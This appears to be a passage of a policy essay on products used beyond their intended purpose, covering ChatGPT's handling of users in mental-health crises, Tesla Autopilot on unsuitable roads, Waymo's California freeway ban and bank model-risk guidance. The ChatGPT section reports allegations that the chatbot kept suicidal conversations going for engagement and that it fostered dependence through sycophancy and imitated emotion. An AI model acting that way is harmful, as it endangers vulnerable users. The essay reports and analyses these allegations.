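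These shares are far below the survey figures because most people who want emotional support are not in crisis. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so 0.15% would be roughly a million people a week.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, since small differences in measurement matter a great deal when something is rare. An invented example shows how much. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, flags 90% of users who really are planning suicide and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, it would flag 1,350 of those and about 1,000 others. The flagged share would be 0.235%, well above the true 0.15%. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

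true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, the formula gives 0.15%. But if the analyst assumed a false-positive rate of 0.15% instead of 0.1%, it would give 0.09%, more than a third lower. OpenAI published neither its error rates nor a margin of error, so its figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. They are also based on what people wrote, not on diagnoses.

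### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began to act before it published the estimates. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company was sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which applied OpenAI's safety guidelines more consistently. The company also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts.

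The October update retrained the default model, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI tested the new version of GPT-5 in two ways. Clinicians compared its answers with those of the older GPT-4o, and an automated grader scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area:

| Area | Fall in undesired answers from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Previous GPT-5, automated score | New GPT-5, automated score |
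|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI had long tested for suicide and self-harm, the area in which the previous GPT-5 scored best. The other two areas became part of its standard tests only with this update. The three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty, but a simple explanation that fits the scores is that OpenAI had fixed the problems it was already testing for. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.1, released the following month, included results for both new areas.

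The clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of answers. A score of 91% therefore measures how well the answers followed OpenAI's guide, which some clinicians would dispute. The company also estimated that answers breaking its guidelines had become 65–80% less common in ordinary use, but it did not publish the rates before and after. If 10% of answers in these conversations had broken the guidelines, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%, while the same fall from 1% would leave 0.35%.

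OpenAI noted that its future measurements may not be comparable with these because its methods will change. Changing methods is reasonable for a new kind of measurement, but outsiders could not tell a real improvement from the effect of a new definition. OpenAI could solve this by running the old and new methods together for a few months and publishing both results.

### False alarms and privacy

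In the example above, more than four in ten of the people flagged were not at risk. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of people instead of 0.1%, only about one flag in eight would be right. The false alarms might include a novelist writing about a suicidal character or a nurse revising for an exam. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a classifier that flagged fewer people would miss more of those in danger. It has still missed some, and reported in its earlier post that harmful content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

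The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. Showing a novelist a hotline number does almost no harm, and moving the conversation to a more careful model does little more. Telling a parent or calling the police can do serious harm if the alarm is false, and sometimes even if it is right, for instance when the parent is causing the distress. A provider should therefore set a low cut-off for the mild responses and a much higher one for those that involve other people.

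Monitoring also means that people or software read conversations that users believed were private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

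A provider that relies on a classifier has to know how often it is wrong, so it is hard to avoid having people read some conversations. A random sample of about 400 flagged conversations is enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within five percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to check. In the example, the classifier misses 150 people among nearly a million whom it did not flag, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of more than 300,000 people to find 50 of them. A better method is to focus on conversations that scored just below the cut-off and read only a small random sample of the rest. The provider can remove names before anyone reads a conversation and delete the text after recording the result.

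### Federal and state rules

On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss medical devices that use generative AI for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any. It asked the committee what evidence and monitoring these devices would need, using the example of a prescription chatbot for adults with depression. The meeting covered products with a medical purpose, which most general-purpose chatbots do not claim to have.

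A company can also stay outside device regulation by presenting its product as an aid to wellbeing. Under its general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. An app can qualify if it offers to help people manage stress but not if it offers to treat an anxiety disorder, even though someone with an anxiety disorder might well use both kinds of app in the same way. However, FDA could reasonably decide that a chatbot which regularly talks to suicidal people is not low-risk, and so is not covered by the policy.

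Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. The law bars anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

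Under the Illinois law, a company could not offer Therabot as therapy without a licensed professional, even though Therabot has been tested in a clinical trial. A general chatbot that isn't presented as therapy can still discuss people's depression with them. The law therefore protects people from false advertising but does little about the use of chatbots for emotional support when no company advertises them for it.

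California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines largely by what they can do. The definition includes systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts software used only for customer service or productivity. A general chatbot could fall under the law even if its maker never intended it as a companion, so this definition suits unplanned uses better than one based on the maker's claims.

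Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services, and they must publish its details. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and prompt the user to take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

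From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret alone, since a company might report more referrals because more of its users are in distress or because its classifier is more sensitive. The state would learn much more if it also required operators to report their number of users and the results of a test on a fixed set of conversations.

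### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety.

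If that is right, monitoring worked but the company failed to act on it. OpenAI disputes the parents' account. In its answer, which ThePrint reported, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. A hundred referrals show that the system detected the danger. The strength of this defence depends on what the chatbot's other replies contained.

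OpenAI also argued that any harm resulted at least in part from Adam's misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. The claim of unforeseeable use is weak, because OpenAI says it had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm. California product law requires makers to account for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

Product liability law applies only if ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has argued in court filings that it is a service, Focal News reported. A maker can be strictly liable for a defective product, so if ChatGPT is a product, the families suing OpenAI might not have to prove the company was careless. If it is a service, they would probably have to prove negligence.

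Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with about a dozen similar cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, the court approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits, including the one over Mathias Habib, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still in dispute.

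In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused in April to put the case on hold for the state cases.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially to parents. This avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, because a state can argue that a safety claim was misleading regardless of who relied on it. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users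 dependent.

### Would strict rules take away help?

Chatbots are available at any hour and cost little or nothing. In a West Health-Gallup survey covered in HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026), 27% of people who had recently used AI for health information did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% were unable to pay for one. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that uninsured adults were among the groups more likely to use AI for mental health advice. If rules required companies to block every conversation about depression, many of these people might get no help.

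Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a survey of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. If they lost access to the chatbot, 74% would have someone else to talk to and 17% would not. The sample is small, with a margin of error of up to 6.8 points, but the result weakens the claim that chatbots are most users' only support. So many people use chatbots for emotional support that 17% of them would still be a large number.

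People who have no one else to talk to also have no one to notice when a chatbot starts agreeing with a delusion. Poor access to therapy justifies building and testing something better, but it doesn't justify accepting an untested product for the people with the fewest alternatives. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 36% of Americans thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% thought they did more to help. These are opinions and can't replace a trial of whether chatbots help.

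Both sides could accept rules that leave ordinary supportive conversation alone and are strict about a few dangerous failures, such as giving information that helps with a suicide attempt or confirming a delusion. A company can test for these failures before release without defining its chatbot as a therapist.

The hardest decision is what a chatbot should do after someone mentions suicide. The Raines fault OpenAI for letting the conversation continue, but ending it could leave a person alone during a crisis. Researchers could compare two cautious designs, one that gives a crisis line and ends the chat, and one that continues a limited, supportive conversation while repeatedly offering to connect the person to a human. A trial with clinicians on call and users' advance consent could measure how many people in each group reached a crisis line or a relative that day.

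## Driver assistance used on roads it was not designed for

Carmakers can detect and block some uses beyond the intended purpose as they happen, because a car's map usually shows what kind of road it is on. Chatbot companies have to study conversations to learn what people use their products for. Tesla designed Autopilot's steering function for motorways, but drivers have also used it on roads where a truck can turn across their path. Tesla has mostly relied on warnings and attention checks rather than blocking such use.

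### Who is driving, and where

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Autopilot's two functions. One keeps a set speed and a safe following distance, and the other, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is "Level 2" driver assistance, meaning that the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, meaning that they drive themselves and nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

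A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as the roads, speeds and weather. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Autosteer is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when it works with a separate city-streets feature. Vehicles join and leave these highways by ramps, so the car should not meet cross traffic.

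A robotaxi must be limited to the conditions it was designed for because it has no driver to take over outside them. After a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla told investigators that such limits did not apply to Level 2 driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it. The argument has some merit, since an attentive driver can brake for a crossing truck on any road. But it makes safety depend on the driver's attention, which tends to weaken when the car does most of the driving.

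### The truck at Williston

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in clear weather on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across the road. His car hit the trailer and he died. In its first investigation of the crash, NHTSA found that Brown neither braked nor steered, and that his last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph less than two minutes before impact.

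The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised the system's design. According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, the system could not identify a truck crossing its path, so it neither braked nor gave a warning.

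Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reported that Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, but that the software let them do so at up to 90 mph. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system had "worked as designed" but gave the driver far too much leeway.

The National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA can order recalls, but it closed its investigation without one and reserved the right to act later.

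### What EA22-002 found

NHTSA began a new investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

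| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and left the roadway | 145 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer by accident and the car left the roadway | 111 |

Thirteen of the crashes in the first group were fatal, with 14 people killed in total. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in these crashes. The groups do not separate motorways from other roads, so it is not possible to tell from them how many drivers were outside the conditions Autosteer was designed for. But NHTSA noted that driving on slippery roads went against Tesla's recommendations.

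Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. A car travelling at 74 mph covers about 165 metres in five seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard on a dry road would stop in about 130 metres, so in many of these cases there was time to avoid a stationary object. The driver did not brake, or braked less than a second before impact, in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response.

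One of the fatal crashes was much like Brown's. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic when it hit the side of a turning truck. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

Many of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which before the recall relied heavily on force on the steering wheel. NHTSA had already seen this in the crashes with emergency vehicles. Of the 11 cars whose data it examined, nine gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact and four gave none at all, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use so freely. Autosteer also switched off when a driver adjusted the steering, which discouraged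 drivers from taking part in the driving, and the name "Autopilot" suggested that they didn't need to.

These findings explain how the crashes happened but do not give a crash rate. Tesla's cars automatically report mostly crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 set off an airbag. Since 2021, a federal order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless systems (NHTSA, 2021). CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes an investigation into whether Tesla repeatedly filed its reports late.

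### The recall, and whether it worked

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had built for the US market with Autosteer. It accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The recall was a free software update, so most owners did not have to visit a garage.

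The update made alerts more prominent, checked attention more strictly just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated lapses. It did not stop drivers from using Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) says that on those roads the car would demand more attention when approaching traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs. Brown's crash happened at an uncontrolled intersection, so that check might not have helped him. Tesla's description also included extra checks whenever a driver used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways.

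NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry the same day into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera covered, its engineers could find no change in the timing of the warnings after the update. A setting meant to prevent drivers from cancelling Autosteer without noticing was off by default on the recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

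Twenty crashes in about four and a half months are not clear evidence of an improvement, even though NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or roughly 18 a month, in the year to August 2023. The 20 were a preliminary count, some reports had probably not arrived, and cars received the update at different times. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separated by whether the car had the update. With those figures it could compare crash rates, although it would still have to allow for differences in roads and drivers.

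By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars, or nearly 99%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows only that Tesla delivered the software. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update works.

### The Benavides verdict

Meanwhile, a jury considered an older crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The road was outside the domain Tesla had set for Autosteer because it had an intersection.

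In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs had made up a story "blaming the car" when McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. The company also said McGee had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

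Tesla's marketing weakened its argument that drivers knew their role. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts a 2016 video, later found to be staged, in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was pending in August, with no sign of a ruling by early December. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that there was no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to cancel or reduce the award.

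U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) argues that product liability law should not create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", an objection that matters most for other makers. It is fair to worry that juries could invent new technical requirements after every crash. But road restrictions were already familiar by 2019. The NTSB had recommended them in 2017, and General Motors was selling a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways.

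Assigning Tesla 33% of the fault is sensible because the crash had two causes. McGee should have been watching the road, and Tesla could have predicted that some drivers would not. It is harder to say whether Tesla's conduct also deserved $200 million in punitive damages.

### Warnings, monitoring and blocking

Carmakers have three main ways to control this kind of misuse. They can tell drivers where not to use the system, check that drivers are paying attention, or prevent the system from working on unsuitable roads.

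Warnings cost little and give drivers information they need, but Tesla's history suggests that they are weak on their own. Brown died on a type of road the instructions ruled out, and the same kind of crash happened in Warrenton seven years later. Drivers who have used a system safely on such a road many times have learned to ignore the manual.

How well monitoring works depends on what it measures. A steering-wheel sensor can detect a hand on the wheel but not whether the driver is looking at the road. In a study published in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. The drivers learned to respond quickly, usually by nudging the wheel, but the warnings did not reliably make them attentive, and they often went back to what they had been doing.

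IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024 and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Autopilot. It looked for cameras or sensors that track both gaze and hands, alerts that escalate quickly, and a procedure that slows the car if the driver doesn't respond. The ratings show that few makers had good monitoring at the time. They do not measure how many crashes good monitoring prevents, and they focus more on whether drivers stay involved than on whether they use the systems on the roads they were designed for.

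Map-based blocking directly limits the roads on which drivers can use the system. No trial has randomly given some drivers a road restriction and compared their crashes with other drivers', so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose drivers using the system on unsuitable roads meet 100 vehicles that cross dangerously close. Suppose also that the system never brakes for these vehicles and that a driver who is looking away always crashes. Assisted drivers look away 10% of the time, and monitoring halves that. Blocking prevents drivers from using the system on 90% of these trips, and on those trips they drive themselves and look away 2% of the time.

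| Control | Crashes on assisted trips | Crashes on unassisted trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blocking | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Blocking leads to fewer crashes here because people pay more attention when they drive themselves. If they looked away in 5% of these encounters instead of 2%, blocking would lead to 5.5 crashes, slightly more than monitoring. A manufacturer that believes its system makes drivers safer on ordinary roads should therefore measure how attentive drivers are with and without it, and publish the results.

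Blocking a system on unsuitable roads does not prevent people from misusing it on suitable ones. Ford's BlueCruise offers hands-free driving only on certain highways and monitors the driver with a camera. In a crash on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB found that neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered before impact.

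A map cannot enforce every limit either. To block use in fog or blinding sun, the car has to detect that visibility is too poor, which is difficult when it relies on the same cameras that the conditions impair. NHTSA is investigating this problem in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. When it upgraded the inquiry in March 2026, NHTSA (2026) reported crashes in which the software did not detect poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In these crashes, the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

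The best design would block Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, use a camera to monitor the driver's attention everywhere else, and reserve warnings for conditions the car cannot detect. Blocking will annoy some careful drivers, but the manufacturer could respond by testing the system on more kinds of road and allowing it on each once the evidence is good enough.

### ISO 21448, step by step

No part had broken at Williston, so the relevant standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". US law does not require carmakers to follow it. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, engineers should make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they have good reason to think the remaining risk is low.

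The standard covers foreseeable misuse, as the EU AI Act does, but excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. This exclusion probably applies to a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor, but it does not apply to one who turns on Autosteer on a rural highway, where the car offers it.

Here is how a maker could apply the standard to a driver who looks away on a road with cross traffic:

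1. **Specify the function and its limits.** Engineers write down that the system keeps its lane and speed on controlled-access highways, and that it may not recognise a vehicle crossing from the side.
2. **Identify the hazard.** The car fails to brake for a trailer at 70 mph. The crash would probably be fatal, and a driver who is looking away can do nothing to prevent it.
3. **Find what triggers it.** One trigger is a performance limit, such as software that cannot distinguish the side of a trailer from the background. Misuse contributes twice, when the driver turns the system on there and again when the driver looks away. The engineers should also ask why drivers do this. Some may not know that a divided highway can have crossings.
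4. **Change the design.** The maker can improve detection, block the system on these roads, monitor the driver's gaze, or combine these measures.
5. **Test the known scenario.** Testers pull a dummy trailer across a track at different speeds, angles and times of day. In a simulator, they measure how long volunteers look away and whether the alerts bring their eyes back in time. They also try to turn the system on at hundreds of real junctions to see whether the block works.
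6. **Search for unknown scenarios.** Engineers vary the scene in simulation and send trained drivers onto unfamiliar roads. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that new hazards appear less than once in 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without finding one. Motorway miles would not count towards this total, because they contain no crossings.
7. **Decide on release, then monitor.** The maker compares the remaining risk with a limit it set in advance. After release it records how often drivers try to use the system on blocked roads, how long they look away, and how often they brake hard for crossing traffic. It also records the miles driven, so that it can calculate rates.

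Field reports can turn an unknown scenario into a known one, and the maker then has to return to the fourth step. Tesla knew about the scenario behind the Warrenton crash by 2016 at the latest, but still let drivers use Autosteer there. More test miles were therefore not needed to reveal it.

### California takes Waymo off the freeway

Regulators can also control the domain themselves. In California, a driverless-car company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which approves where and under what conditions its cars can operate. The DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a map Waymo filed with the state. Less than a year later, the DMV removed part of the company's domain.

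On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

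Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, although the order applied only in California. This was its second freeway pause of the year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

The DMV acted within a week of the Route 101 incident, while the NTSB's recommendation on Autopilot has gone unfulfilled for nine years. This is partly because Waymo needs a permit that the state can amend, whereas a US carmaker can sell driver assistance without prior approval, and NHTSA has to establish a safety defect before it can force a recall. Restrictions on robotaxis are also easier to enforce, because the company can remove freeways from their routes without relying on drivers to obey.

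Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo also says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent IIHS study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin.

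IIHS could do this study only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reported that no other major robotaxi operator releases its mileage. The researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the crash reports, some because they were duplicates. Adding mileage to the federal order would be an easy improvement, and companies should also have to report miles driven with Level 2 systems, listed by type of road.

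Waymo's good average does not show that the DMV was wrong, because an average over all roads can hide a serious danger on a few of them. Suppose 1% of the company's miles were near freeway roadworks and its injury-crash rate there was five times that of human drivers. If its rate everywhere else was 82% lower than theirs, its overall rate would still be about 77% lower. A regulator is therefore right to judge each part of the domain separately. The drawback is that some passengers will now make freeway trips with human drivers, who may be more dangerous on the rest of the route.

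California's DMV will bar Waymo robotaxis from all freeways until Waymo proves that it has fixed the safety hazards, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). A software update alone should not be enough. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses, and reported that every car already had the fix. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that recall on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix.

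Waymo could stage freeway closures with different cones, signs, lighting and police vehicles. By the 3/n rule, even 300 tests without a failure would be consistent with ten incursions per 1,000 closures, which is too many for a fleet that passes roadworks every day. The DMV could ask for several thousand simulated closures, check a sample of them on a track, and then let Waymo return to a few freeways with a safety driver in each car before allowing driverless trips again.

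## Bank models used for a new purpose

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, how much to set aside for losses and which payments look fraudulent. A bank often builds, approves and uses a model itself, so it can control the model's purpose from start to finish. Since 2011, in response to the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators have told banks to treat the wrong use of a sound model as a risk in itself. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* recounts that banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a severe downturn, and that too few independent people had challenged those models.

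### The guidance in force

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The new guidance comes from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main idea that even an accurate model can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". A bank that extends a model to a new use should review its existing controls and consider further analysis of that use.

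A bank could consider the analysis and decide against it. The agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 was also issued as guidance, but American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule.

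The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" but still covers other machine learning. The agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. The exclusion was still in place on 3 December 2026, when Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* warned auditors not to mistake it for an exemption from oversight.

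### How the method works

The developers start by writing down what the model is for, because that determines which data and tests they need. The bank then enters the model in an inventory. The agencies leave the details of the inventory to each bank, but a bank can use it to spot a new use only if it lists the approved ones. "Card default model" is a poor entry. A better one would specify that the model predicts whether a cardholder will default within a year, and that the bank has approved it for card applications but not for business lending.

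Validation normally comes before first use. Reviewers check whether the design, assumptions and data suit the decision, and whether the model works on customers and periods that its developers did not use to build it. The agencies call this scrutiny "effective challenge". It requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Standing is probably the hardest to secure, since a reviewer may have to tell the head of a profitable business to stop using a model.

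Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 customers a 2% chance of default, about 200 of them should have defaulted. The bank also watches for changes in its products, customers and markets. If the model's performance gets worse, the bank can recalibrate it, rebuild it or apply an overlay (a manual correction to the output). A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should then limit that use or monitor it more closely.

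The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even when the supplier withholds the code or data. The bank can run the model on several thousand past customers whose outcomes it knows, change one input at a time to see whether the score changes sensibly, and compare the results with a simple model of its own. Google's *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance* argues that regulators should rely mainly on this kind of outcome testing, and that suppliers should document what a bank needs to use and validate the model. Google has an interest in disclosing less, but its argument is sound when the bank has plenty of past outcomes.

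When a bank puts a model to a new use, it may have no data on outcomes, so the details the supplier withholds matter more. If the supplier won't say whether it used data from small businesses to build a credit score, the bank should assume it didn't, and either limit the score to a small trial or buy another one.

### From credit cards to small businesses

Suppose a bank has a model that accurately predicts which credit card customers will default within a year. The bank's business team wants to set credit limits for small firms using the same score, based on the owner's personal credit history. All the numbers in this example are invented.

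Several assumptions behind a consumer credit model fail when a bank uses it for small businesses. The model's developers studied people, many with a regular salary, but a café's income depends on the season and a builder's on whether clients pay. The same input can also mean something different for a business. A cardholder who suddenly borrows up to the limit may be in financial trouble, but a shop that does so in November may be buying stock for Christmas. Firms in one town or trade also tend to fail together, which makes a bad year worse than a bank would expect from the average.

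The decision is different too. The model predicts default at the limits cardholders already have. To set a limit, the bank has to know how much a firm would owe if it defaulted, and whether a larger limit would itself make default more likely. The expected loss on an account is

expected loss = chance of default × amount owed at default × share of that amount lost

| | Card customer | Small firm, using the card model | Small firm, actual |
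|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | $5,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance of default within a year | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Owed at default | $4,500 | $36,000 | $38,000 |
| Share lost | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected loss per account | $72 | $576 | $1,520 |

If the bank earns $1,000 a year from each firm before losses, it expects a profit of $424 per account but loses $520. The bank's routine monitoring of its card business would not reveal the problem, because the model is as accurate for cardholders as before.

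The bank should first test the score on its own past business loans. It could take 3,000 loans that its loan officers approved by hand and score each owner using only the information available on the day of the loan. If 150 of the firms defaulted within a year, the default rate was 5%, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. A model that predicted 2% is clearly wrong for these firms. The rate among all applicants is probably higher, because the loan officers turned away the weakest applicants.

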